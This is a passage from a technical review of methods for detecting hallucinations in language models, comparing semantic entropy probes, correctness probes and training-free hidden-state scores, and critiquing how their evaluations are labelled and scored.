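Mistakes in grouping can make the entropy estimate too high, whereas small samples tend to make it too low. If ten answers all mean the same thing but the entailment model wrongly puts one in its own group, the estimate is 0.33 nats instead of 0. McCabe and colleagues compared automatic groupings with a person's on 131 questions that each had several acceptable answers, using 100 responses per question from GPT-4o mini. Their entailment model agreed with the person on 85% of pairs of responses when the responses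 had several meanings, and on 89% when they all meant the same thing. Wrongly splitting off about six of 100 responses would produce the 11% error rate in the second case.

The sampling settings affect the entropy that the labels estimate. If a model chooses between two one-word answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the probabilities become 0.988 and 0.012 at temperature 0.5, and the entropy drops from 0.33 to 0.07 nats. Excluding unlikely tokens can also lower the entropy. If the possible first words have probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08, the 90% cutoff that Kossen and colleagues used excludes the second, so the entropy is 0 however many samples they draw.

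Turning the entropy into a high or low label removes some of these errors and magnifies others. With a threshold of 1 nat, entropies of 0 and 0.33 both give a low label. But if the true probabilities for the composer's birthplace are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.90, and about 15% of ten-sample draws will wrongly give a high label. If a model usually gives the same answer each time it is sampled, as many preference-tuned models do, the threshold may be close to zero, and one missed or misgrouped answer can then change the label.

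Soft labels are meant to make the threshold less abrupt. Kossen and colleagues made theirs by passing each entropy through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve centred on the threshold. A question exactly at the threshold gets 0.5, and labels approach 0 or 1 further away. They report no improvement from soft labels but give no figures. One possible reason is that logistic regression already learns something similar from hard labels. If similar questions near the threshold are labelled high half the time and low half the time, the best-fitting output for them is about 0.5. Soft labels also don't correct errors in the entropy estimates.

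### Errors that average out and errors that the probe learns

Random errors in the labels mean the probe needs more training examples, but they needn't change how it eventually ranks questions. Suppose 15% of labels flip at random, regardless of the hidden state. Among questions with a 90% chance of high entropy, 78% will be labelled high, and among those with a 10% chance, 22% will. The probe's outputs move towards 50%, but their order stays the same. As a rough rule, a flip rate of r requires 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many examples, or about twice as many here.

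This is a reason to use more questions instead of more samples per question. A budget of 20,000 generations covers 2,000 questions with ten samples each, 4,000 with five, or 625 with 32. The larger sets have noisier labels but more questions to average over. However, five samples miss more rare meanings, and adding questions doesn't remove that bias.

Systematic errors depend on the question or the answer, so a probe can learn to reproduce them. If the entailment model regularly treats "Lyon" and "France" as different answers, questions about places will get high uncertainty labels too often, and the probe can learn to give them high scores. Training the probe on more data labeled the same way makes it learn this error better.

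The most important systematic error occurs when the model repeats a wrong answer across samples, which gives that answer a low entropy label. More samples or perfect grouping would not change the label. It correctly measures entropy, and is an error only when someone uses the probe to find wrong answers. Training on such labels teaches the probe to give these answers low risk scores, even if the hidden states contain some sign that they are wrong.

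### Errors in correctness labels

A label based on a reference answer can mark a misconception as wrong even if the model repeats it across samples. Kossen and colleagues object that these correctness labels are external to the model and can be noisy. The amount of noise depends on how the researcher compares the model's answer with the reference.

Many studies judge whether an answer is correct by counting the words it shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Its score, from 0 to 1, combines the fractions of the answer and the reference that this sequence covers. A common rule treats an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3. This rule rejects the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" when the reference is just "Paris", because the score is 0.29. It also accepts the wrong answer "The capital of France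 is Lyon", which scores 0.83 when the reference is "The capital of France is Paris".

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) had three people assess each of 200 answers from Mistral 7B. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as wrong were wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o mini marked as wrong after checking them against the references. Each method caught 96% of the wrong answers. The sample deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed, so error rates should be lower on ordinary answers.

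The choice of labels changed some detectors' scores much more than others. With Mistral 7B on Google search questions, the AUROC of perplexity, a score based on the average token probability, fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 with labels from the language model judge. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the ROUGE-L score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729 on the same questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the same change in labels raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.769 to 0.832.

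*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) explains why label errors affect detectors differently. If the errors are unrelated to a detector's scores, they pull its AUROC towards 0.5. When 10% of the answers marked wrong are right and 10% of those marked right are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every detector's AUROC moves the same fraction of the way to 0.5, so their ranking does not change. If the errors are related to the scores, the ranking can change. For example, ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers as wrong, which raises the measured AUROC of any detector that gives long answers high risk scores.

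Santilli and colleagues evaluated eight uncertainty methods using seven ways of labelling correctness. Answer length alone was competitive under word-overlap labels but came last under labels from language model judges. Janiak and colleagues found length more informative. Under their judge's labels, the length of a single answer reached an AUROC of 0.693 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy.

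A correctness probe trained on word-overlap labels can learn to detect answer length, and testing it on the same kind of labels would not reveal the mistake. Language model judges reduce this risk. Santilli and colleagues compared labeling methods with human ratings of 450 answers and found that the judges matched the ratings best and depended least on length. Judges can still share errors with a detector, especially if the same model is used for both, and their reliability varies with the model and the prompt. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge against human ratings before using it on a new task.

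Entropy and correctness labels can also disagree when neither is wrong. Janiak and colleagues, for example, count a refusal to answer as a hallucination. If a model refuses a question in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero. An entropy probe therefore learns to give the question a low score, while a correctness probe trained on their labels learns to give it a high one.

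## Choosing between semantic entropy and correctness as the target

Semantic entropy depends only on the model's own answers, while correctness also depends on facts about the world. If a country moves its capital after a model is trained, the model's hidden states and answers to a question about the capital stay the same, and so does its semantic entropy, but its answer becomes wrong. No probe could detect this change from the hidden states. Correctness probes work only because models tend to process questions they get right differently from questions they get wrong.

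### Where the two labels disagree

The two labels usually agree, because models tend to repeat answers they have learned and to give different answers when they guess. The table shows a hypothetical model's results on 1,000 questions.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Samples agree (low entropy) | 550 | 100 |
| Samples disagree (high entropy) | 150 | 200 |

The labels conflict on 250 questions, 100 with consistent wrong answers and 150 with inconsistent right answers. An entropy probe learns to give the first group low risk scores and the second group high ones, and a correctness probe learns the reverse. An entropy probe that predicted every high or low entropy label correctly would still miss a third of the 300 errors, and its AUROC for detecting errors would be 0.73. If 100 of the inconsistent errors became consistent, that AUROC would fall to 0.56, even if the probe still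 predicted every entropy label correctly.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested error detectors on self-consistent errors separately from other errors. They drew 15 samples per question at temperature 0.5 and called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the greedy answer. Across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, semantic entropy separated these errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. It can do worse than chance because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy, while some right answers have more. Correctness probes trained on self-consistent errors scored 0.75 to 0.86 when tested on the same dataset and 0.69 to 0.79 on the other.

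Some of that success could come from uncertainty the samples didn't reveal. If a model chooses between two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance that fifteen samples all give the likelier answer from 21% to 83%. *HACK* (2025) likewise found more high-certainty errors in Mistral models at the lower temperature. But the answer's token probabilities, which should reflect any such uncertainty, gave an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.63 on the self-consistent errors, so the probes were probably using something else as well.

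### Familiar and unseen tasks

Kossen and colleagues trained logistic regression probes to predict either semantic entropy or correctness, using equal numbers of examples, and scored both on how well they detected wrong answers. On new questions from the training dataset, the two did about equally well. The entropy probe's AUROC ranged from 0.020 lower to 0.028 higher than the correctness probe's on average, depending on the model and answer length.

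Entropy probes outperformed correctness probes for every model on datasets that the probes hadn't seen. With short answers, they led by 10.5 points for Mistral 7B, 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini, 7.9 for Llama 2 70B and 7.7 for Llama 2 7B. With sentence-length answers, they led by 6.2 points for Llama 3 70B and 2.2 for Llama 2 70B.

Each average covers only four datasets, so it must be about 3.2 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. Four of the six averages on unseen tasks meet that threshold, but none of the six on familiar data do. Every model was tested on the same four datasets, so the six leads are not independent confirmations.

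The paper's main text describes the unseen-task test as training on one dataset and testing on the others, but a figure caption describes training on every dataset except the test one. According to an appendix, the averages come from probes trained on a single dataset. A correctness probe trained on only one dataset is more likely to learn features that don't hold on others, so the semantic entropy probe's lead might be smaller if both were trained on several.

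The choice of datasets and the way correctness was judged may also have affected the size of the entropy probes' lead. For Llama 2 7B, the gap was particularly large on BioASQ, which differs from the other datasets because it has yes-no questions. The researchers judged short answers by word overlap. A correctness probe can learn which answers this rule wrongly rejects, which improves its score on familiar data but can hurt it on a dataset whose answers have a different form. This can't fully explain the lead, because entropy probes also led on sentence-length answers, which GPT-4 models judged.

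The two kinds of probe also use different layers. For Llama 2 7B, the researchers chose layers 28 to 32 for entropy and 18 to 22 for correctness, based on scores on familiar data, and those layers may not be the best ones for new tasks. This choice doesn't explain why entropy probes did better on unseen tasks with that model, because they outperformed correctness probes across its layers.

### Is entropy easier to read?

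Kossen and colleagues suggest that hidden states encode semantic entropy more directly than correctness, because entropy is internal to the model and correctness labels come from outside it. As evidence, they report that on familiar data their probes predicted entropy labels considerably better than correctness probes predicted correctness labels.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because errors in the correctness labels lower the measured AUROC even if the probe reads the hidden states perfectly well, and the yes-no questions make entropy look easier to predict. An easier target should also help on familiar data, where entropy probes had no clear lead. Entropy probes may predict their target more accurately but lose the benefit because entropy is only a proxy for correctness. Even then, something else must explain why the relative performance of the two kinds of probe changes on unseen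 tasks.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, provide better evidence that hidden states reflect how a model produces an answer more than whether the answer is true. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago can use that association both to say correctly where he taught law and to name the wrong birthplace. To find such errors in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They classified an error as associated if the probabilities changed more than they did for the average correct answer.

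Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 1,406 depended on the subject as strongly as right answers do. Existing detectors separated these errors from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the remaining errors. The cut-off used to select them partly guarantees that they resemble right answers. But the resemblance also appeared when the researchers altered the hidden states directly, which they hadn't done to sort the errors.

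Associated errors were most common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views and 1% for those with the fewest. A detector tested mainly on obscure facts could therefore look better than it would on the questions people usually ask. The researchers sorted these errors by how the model produced them, so the errors aren't necessarily consistent across samples. They are also a problem for correctness probes, which helps explain why correctness is hard to read from hidden states but not why correctness probes lose more performance on new tasks.

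### Do correctness probes learn the dataset?

Kossen and colleagues' other explanation is that a correctness probe learns features specific to its training data. For example, it might learn to recognise a subject in which the model does badly, but which might rarely appear in other data. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that probes transfer better between some tasks than others, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that correctness probes for different tasks rely on largely unrelated directions in the hidden states.

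Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, looked at what such training teaches. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the right option. A linear probe produced the prediction, but the researchers also adjusted the models' own weights, unlike in the probes described so far. They compared each prediction with that probability, which they call accuracy, and with a measure of how concentrated the model's answers are:

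consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy over the M options. Consistency is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when all options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01. Its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. A prediction near 0.01 would show that the model had learned to detect this error, while one near 0.88 would show only that it had learned to predict its consistency.

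Whether the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy or consistency depended on how close the test questions were to the training data. In arithmetic, the training data included harder multiplications and easy additions, and the test questions were easy multiplications. The predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy, by 0.27 on average. In science and medicine, the researchers held out whole subjects from training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, and the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency, by 0.12. Predictions from models trained on arithmetic also correlated more strongly with consistency when the models were tested on science and medicine.

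For Qwen3.5 9B on the held-out medical subjects, predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the rate expected from random guessing among four options. But on many questions, the model chose the right option far less often than that because it consistently chose the same wrong one. Although it had been trained on its own accuracy, it still rated many of these answers as likely to be right.

The models learned to track consistency early in training. In science and medicine, they later learned their accuracy on individual training questions, but this didn't extend to the held-out subjects. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency in science and medicine, but the advantage for accuracy in arithmetic shrank to 0.02. These layers come well before the model computes its output probabilities, so the probe wasn't simply reading those probabilities.

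These results support the idea that correctness probes learn patterns specific to their training dataset, and they suggest that the part that transfers is largely uncertainty. But in the tests by Kossen and colleagues, correctness probes did worse than entropy probes on unfamiliar questions. A likely reason is that the dataset-specific patterns still affect the correctness probe's scores on questions where they are no longer informative. The studies also differ in scale and format, since Kossen and colleagues trained on at most 2,000 free-form questions and Yax and colleagues on more than 100,000 multiple-choice questions in their larger datasets.

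### Separating uncertainty from incorrectness

A study of individual features also suggests that much of what predicts correctness is uncertainty. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on multiple-choice exam questions. These networks rewrite a hidden state as thousands of features, most of them zero for any given input. The researchers counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain.

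A feature counted as an uncertainty feature if it was more active for uncertain right answers than for confident right ones, and as an incorrectness feature if it was more active for confident wrong answers than for confident right ones. In Llama, 700 features met only the uncertainty criterion, 255 met only the incorrectness criterion and 102 met both.

When tested layer by layer, the 255 pure incorrectness features predicted whether an answer was right hardly better than chance. Three mixed features from one layer reached an AUROC of 0.787, close to the 0.805 from the entropy of the model's probabilities over the four options. When the researchers suppressed 55 mixed features, Llama became much more certain but only slightly more accurate. Its average entropy fell from 0.82 to 0.21, while its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.0%.

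The evidence for a separate set of incorrectness features is fragile. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. When they split the questions at the median entropy instead of comparing the extreme quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in that category, and most of the others moved to the mixed category. The near-chance result also came from a test that included uncertain errors, and the way the researchers selected these features gives no reason to expect them to detect such errors. Scoring the features only on confident answers would better test whether they can detect confident errors.

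A probe can also be useful when each individual feature is weak, because it can combine many weak signals. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that no single feature in a small GPT-2 model explained more than 6% of the variation in correctness, while linear probes explained over 35%.

### Which target to use

A developer who has no reference answers and no one to judge the model's answers has to use semantic entropy as the target. If correctness labels are available and live questions resemble the training questions, a correctness probe is the better default. It needs one generated answer per training question instead of eleven, and it may detect errors that the model repeats. Phillips and colleagues later found that, averaged over four models, correctness probes outperformed entropy probes on two of three familiar datasets and matched them on the third.

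Semantic entropy is the safer target if the labelled questions are all of one kind and the live questions will differ from them. Developers who can collect real users' questions can also reduce this mismatch by sampling answers and training the entropy probe on those questions, without checking which answers are right.

Distribution shift is less of a problem for correctness probes when their training labels cover many kinds of question. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for Llama 3.3 70B trained on one kind of truthfulness failed on some others, but that training on all of them together worked well on all. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained on many datasets to avoid overfitting to one, and found that 800 examples from each were enough. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*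 (2025), by several of the researchers who proposed semantic entropy probes, returned to factuality as the target and reported that its probes generalise to unfamiliar model outputs. A developer can test whether a probe generalises to new kinds of question by leaving one kind out of training at a time and testing the probe on it.

If self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, would do serious harm, an entropy probe isn't enough, however well it transfers. This may matter more for larger models. In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A probe trained on correctness labels can learn from self-consistent errors but may still not detect them, so the developer should compare its scores for right and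 wrong answers on questions where all the samples agree. If the AUROC there is close to 0.5, the correctness probe adds little to an entropy probe. If it is clearly higher, combining the two probes' scores may detect more errors than either does alone.

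## Scores computed from hidden states without training a probe

A probe learns from labels which patterns in a hidden state go with wrong or uncertain answers. Several methods instead use a fixed formula to measure how hidden states are spread out or how they change from layer to layer, since either may differ when a model is guessing. Such a formula would need neither reference answers nor thousands of training samples, and it couldn't pick up accidental features of a training dataset. But some of these methods still sample several answers for every question, and others train a small network.

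### EigenScore: spread across several answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, measure disagreement among sampled answers by comparing their hidden states instead of checking entailment. They sample ten answers and take one hidden state from each, at the last token in the middle layer. They subtract from each hidden state the average of its own numbers, then compute the dot product of every pair. For K answers, the dot products form a K × K matrix G, and the score is

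EigenScore = (1/K) ln det(G + αI).

Here det is the determinant, I is the identity matrix, and α = 0.001 keeps the determinant above zero. A higher score means more disagreement.

For two answers, the determinant of G is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span. Suppose each hidden state has only four numbers, and the first answer's hidden state is (1, −1, 0, 0).

| Second answer's hidden state | Determinant, with α | EigenScore |
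|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0, 0), identical | 0.004 | −2.76 |
| (0.9, −1.1, 0.1, 0.1), similar | 0.084 | −1.24 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1), unrelated | 4.004 | 0.69 |

With ten answers, the determinant is the product of ten eigenvalues, which measure spread along ten perpendicular directions. Ten nearly identical answers give one large eigenvalue and nine close to α = 0.001, each of which adds about ln 0.001, or −6.9, to the sum of logarithms. Each additional distinct meaning tends to add another large eigenvalue, so EigenScore behaves somewhat like a count of meanings.

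Chen and colleagues justify the formula by noting that the log-determinant of a covariance matrix gives the entropy of a Gaussian distribution, up to a constant. But a covariance matrix measures spread around the average across answers, while their formula subtracts from each hidden state the average of that state's own entries, which leaves in whatever the answers have in common. The score also depends on the magnitude of the hidden states. Doubling every number in both vectors of the "unrelated" example raises the score from 0.69 to 2.08, although the angle between them stays the same.

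EigenScore needs no training, but it still requires ten generated answers and avoids only the entailment checks used in semantic entropy. Like semantic entropy, it also misses errors that the model repeats across answers. Chen and colleagues try to reduce this problem by clipping extreme values in the second-to-last layer during generation, so that the model produces fewer overconfident answers. Clipping therefore changes the model's answers as well as how its uncertainty is measured.

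### Spread within a single answer

LLM-Check, a 2024 method by Sriramanan and colleagues, applies a similar formula to the tokens of one answer, so it needs no extra samples. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the score for an answer of m tokens as

score = (2/m) Σ ln σ_i,

where the σ_i are the singular values of the matrix of hidden states at one layer. Their squares are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between tokens, so this is again a log-determinant, divided by the number of tokens.

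Spread within an answer is harder to interpret than spread between answers. If a model gives ten answers with ten different meanings, that is good evidence it is guessing, but the tokens of a sentence should differ anyway. EigenScore treats high spread between answers as the warning sign, while *D2HScore* (2025), another training-free method, looks for low spread among the tokens of an answer.

Dividing by m doesn't fully remove the effect of length. Each token multiplies the determinant by the squared distance between its hidden state and the space spanned by the earlier ones. That space grows with every token, so later hidden states tend to lie closer to it, and the average logarithm tends to fall as an answer gets longer.

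LLM-Check also has a version based on attention weights, which determine how much each token's hidden state takes from that token and from each earlier one. The weights for one token sum to one. The score averages the logarithm of the weight a_ii that each token gives to itself:

attention score = (1/m) Σ ln a_ii.

This is also a log-determinant. Because tokens can't attend to later tokens, the matrix of attention weights has only zeros above its diagonal, so its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) applies both versions to reasoning models and interprets weak self-attention as a possible sign of hallucination.

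Length affects this score strongly. If every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, and we ignore the question for simplicity, the score is −0.96 for a five-token answer and −2.97 for a 50-token answer. The longer answer therefore looks riskier regardless of its content.

Effective rank measures how many directions the hidden states of an answer really use. Janiak and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Progress*, adapted it as a hallucination score, normally computed at the final layer. They divide each eigenvalue λ_k by the sum of all of them to get p_k, and compute

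effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k).

Eigenvalues of 6, 3 and 1 give an entropy of 0.90, the same as in the example of the composer's birthplace, and an effective rank of 2.45. Doubling every hidden state changes neither value, because both depend only on the eigenvalues' proportions. But the effective rank of an answer can't exceed its number of tokens, m, so a one-word answer always has a low effective rank, while a paragraph can have a much higher one.

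*D-Score* (2026) uses a simpler count, the number of singular values that are large relative to the largest. It reports better results than other common detection methods on two datasets and three open models. This count also can't exceed the number of vectors used to compute it, so it needs the same check against answer length.

Without a trained probe, attention may provide a more useful signal than hidden states. *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) found that activation values overlapped heavily between hallucinated and factual outputs, while the entropy of the attention weights differed between them in both datasets examined. The hidden states may still contain the information, because a trained probe can combine many weak signals.

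### The path from layer to layer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, look at how the hidden states change on the way up through the model. They average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at each layer, which gives one vector per layer, from h_0 at the input to h_L at the top. Two quantities describe the path between them:

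path length = (1/L) Σ ‖h_{l+1} − h_l‖ / ‖h_L − h_0‖

turning = (1/L) Σ angle(h_l, h_{l+1}) / angle(h_0, h_L)

The first score, CoE-R, is path length minus turning. For example, in a two-layer model whose vectors start at (1, 0) and end at (0, 1), a middle vector of (1, 1) gives a path length of 0.71, a turning of 0.5 and a CoE-R of 0.21. A middle vector of (2, 2) raises the path length to 1.58 and leaves the turning at 0.5, so CoE-R rises to 1.08.

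In Qwen2 7B, the hidden-state paths were longer and turned less for right answers than for wrong ones, so Wang and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that the answer is right. They compare the longer path to slow, deliberate human thinking. The analogy is loose because every token passes through the same number of layers whether the answer is right or wrong.

The second score, CoE-C, is less sensitive to one abnormally large step. It treats each step as an arrow in a plane, with the distance as its length and the angle as its direction. The score is the length of the average arrow. CoE-C doesn't divide the distances by the distance from start to end, so larger hidden states again give higher scores.

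Neither score needs training or extra samples, and both use every layer, so there is no need to choose a layer. Averaged over seven models, CoE-C reached an AUROC of 0.752 on mathematics, compared with 0.661 for the best of ten baselines in that area. The corresponding figures were 0.635 and 0.552 on reasoning, 0.639 and 0.561 on knowledge questions, and 0.650 and 0.593 on reading comprehension, with the best baseline chosen separately for each area.

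The ten baselines include neither semantic entropy nor answer length. Length matters here because the models wrote out their reasoning, sometimes over thousands of tokens, and may write more on hard questions. Averaging over tokens also makes the vectors depend on length, because differences between tokens cancel out more in a long answer.

Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, follow each token separately. For every layer l, they compute s_l, the cosine similarity between the token's hidden state there and its hidden state at the final layer. They smooth this curve and find the layer τ, from layer 10 upwards, where it bends most sharply. Two numbers then describe the token:

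stability = 1 − variance of s_1, …, s_τ

convergence = average rise in s per layer from τ to L

The method adds the two with equal weight and combines the tokens using one selected head, which is one of several sets of attention weights in a layer. It needs no trained classifier or extra answers, but it needs example questions to select the head. Bu and colleagues suggest using the target task's training or validation data for this.

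The convergence formula fits the theory badly. Since s_L is always 1, the average rise is (1 − s_τ)/(L − τ). In a 32-layer model with τ = 20, a token with a similarity of 0.9 at layer 20 gets a convergence of 0.008, while one with a similarity of 0.4 gets 0.05. The second token therefore gets the higher confidence score, although Bu and colleagues start from the observation that confident predictions settle in early layers.

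The method still had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in all 24 combinations of model and question-answering dataset, including 0.837 against 0.751 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Google search questions. It is unclear why it performs so well. For Qwen 7B on SQuAD, stability alone scored 0.410 and convergence alone 0.498, but together they reached 0.719. Adding two scores that are no better than chance can produce a useful one if their errors cancel, but the paper doesn't show that this happens.

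The new score's correlations with semantic entropy are also odd, because all 24 are slightly positive (0.014 to 0.135). The new score is supposed to be high when the model is confident, and semantic entropy is high when it is uncertain, so the two should be negatively correlated if both work, unless the researchers reversed the sign of one. Bu and colleagues judged correctness with text-matching measures such as ROUGE-L and didn't compare their method with answer length. An independent test with better labels would show how much of the method's advantage remains.

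Generating fewer answers explains only part of the reported speed-up. For Qwen 7B, computation time fell from about 25 hours to one, although the sampling baseline generated only about five answers per question. The rest of the speed-up comes from avoiding other overhead in the baseline's code.

### Distance from known answers

A density score measures how far a new hidden state lies from a collection of reference hidden states. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

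D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where μ is the average of the reference states and S is their covariance matrix. The formula measures distance relative to the normal variation in each direction. If the reference states have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, a displacement of 5 gives a distance of 5 in the first and only 0.5 in the second.

This method requires no classifier and no extra answers, but it needs reference data. If the reference answers must be right, someone has to check them. S is also difficult to estimate. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from 2,000 reference answers has no inverse. The developer must therefore compress the hidden states first or add a constant to the diagonal of S. The developer must also choose a layer.

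A large distance shows that a hidden state is unusual, which may be unrelated to whether the answer is wrong. A correct answer can be far from the references because it is longer, in another format or about a new subject, and an answer that repeats a common misconception about a familiar subject may be close to them. Density scores are therefore better for detecting that live questions differ from the reference questions than for ranking answers to similar questions.

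### FLUE: random mixtures of layers

Gao, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUE*, imitate sampling within a single pass. They select consecutive layers whose hidden states have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 and convert each layer's hidden state into scores for every possible next token. They then mix the layers' scores ten times, each time with random weights that sum to one, to get ten predictions for each token. The more the layers disagree, the more these predictions differ.

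A small convolutional network turns the resulting sequence of token uncertainties into one score for the answer, so FLUE requires training even though it avoids repeated sampling. The random mixtures measure how much the layers disagree about each token of the answer the model has already written. They never produce a different answer, so the trained network has to infer the answer's overall uncertainty from that disagreement.

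Gao and colleagues prove that the mixtures approximate Monte Carlo dropout, an established method that runs a model repeatedly with random parts switched off. The proof applies in the limit where the layers' hidden states point in the same direction and the random weights become equal. The mixtures have no randomness left in that limit, so the proof gives little support for using them when the layers differ.

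In the FLUE paper's experiments with eight models, FLUE had a higher average AUROC than semantic entropy on TriviaQA (0.808 against 0.767), Google search questions (0.775 against 0.751) and SQuAD (0.800 against 0.754). It did worse on arithmetic problems (0.770 against 0.869) and biomedical questions (0.807 against 0.867). With Llama 2 7B, a test on SQuAD took 15 minutes with FLUE and 76 with semantic entropy.

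The averages don't show how poorly FLUE did on Llama 3.1 8B, the newest model in the comparison. There it averaged 0.635 across the five datasets, while semantic entropy averaged 0.805. FLUE scored below 0.58 on SQuAD and the biomedical questions. Gao and colleagues don't explain why, so anyone using FLUE on a new model would need to test it on that model first.

### Comparison with answer length

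Janiak and colleagues ran the most informative independent test. Besides effective rank, they tested EigenScore and LLM-Check's hidden-state score on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared them with the number of tokens in the answer. The table gives average AUROC over three question-answering datasets, without example answers in the prompt. GPT-4o mini is again the judge.

| Score | Answers sampled | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels |
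|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 1 | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| LLM-Check, hidden states | 1 | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Effective rank | 1 | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 10 | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |

Under word-overlap labels, answer length does better than every other score for both models, because ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers as wrong. Chen and colleagues also used ROUGE-L in their original tests of EigenScore, with a stricter threshold of 0.5. Under the judge's labels, effective rank does slightly worse than length, and LLM-Check's score performs close to chance. EigenScore does better than length, but by only 0.012 for Mistral, and it requires ten answers.

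Janiak and colleagues also measured how strongly each score correlated with answer length. The correlation for EigenScore was 0.83 with Llama and 0.89 with Mistral, compared with 0.76 and 0.80 for effective rank and 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. EigenScore may follow length because long answers differ more in wording, and the last token's hidden state reflects the words just before it as well as the meaning. LLM-Check's score correlated only weakly with length (−0.19 for one model and 0.31 for the other), but it was of little use for finding errors.

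A detector that relies on answer length can find some real errors. When Janiak and colleagues asked for longer answers to the same questions, accuracy fell from 69.7% with the most concise prompt to 60.4% with the most verbose. But counting tokens doesn't require access to hidden states, so a hidden-state score has to add information beyond length. A simple check is to compute the score's AUROC separately among answers of similar length.

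Perplexity is another baseline that needs no training and no extra samples. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* used five samples per question and labels from GPT-4o mini. On question answering, perplexity beat EigenScore for all four models, by 7 to 14 points of AUROC. EigenScore's AUROC there averaged between 0.59 and 0.64, about the same as semantic entropy's. But on code generation, EigenScore beat perplexity for three of the four models, by 5 to 23 points.

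### Choosing a direction, a layer and a threshold

A formula without learned weights still leaves choices that usually require labelled answers, such as whether a high score means right or wrong. Wang and colleagues set the direction for Chain-of-Embedding by comparing right and wrong answers from one model on four of the six datasets they later used for testing. That direction didn't hold for every model. On mathematics with Qwen1.5 7B, CoE-R scored 0.384 and EigenScore 0.356, both worse than chance. Reversing the scores would give 0.616 and 0.644, but a developer would need labels to know to reverse them. CoE-C, with the same intended direction, scored 0.772 on the same questions.

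Published results can hide this problem. *OpenHalDet*'s main results contain more than 500 AUROCs, many of them between 0.50 and 0.55 and none below 0.50. If a score carries almost no information, its AUROC should fall slightly below 0.50 about half the time. The most likely explanation is that each score's direction was chosen after the labels were seen. Janiak and colleagues' results show the same pattern. In both cases, a score with a direction fixed in advance could do worse than the published number.

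The choice of layer has a similar effect. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* follows Sriramanan and colleagues in setting a threshold for every layer on a balanced set of labelled answers, then keeping the layer that does best. Suppose the set has 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and the score carries no information at any of 32 layers. Each layer's AUROC would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the layers were independent and the developer could also choose whether high or low scores indicate a wrong answer, the best layer would typically reach 0.63. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect would be smaller, but a few dozen labels are still too few to determine whether the best layer is informative or did well by chance.

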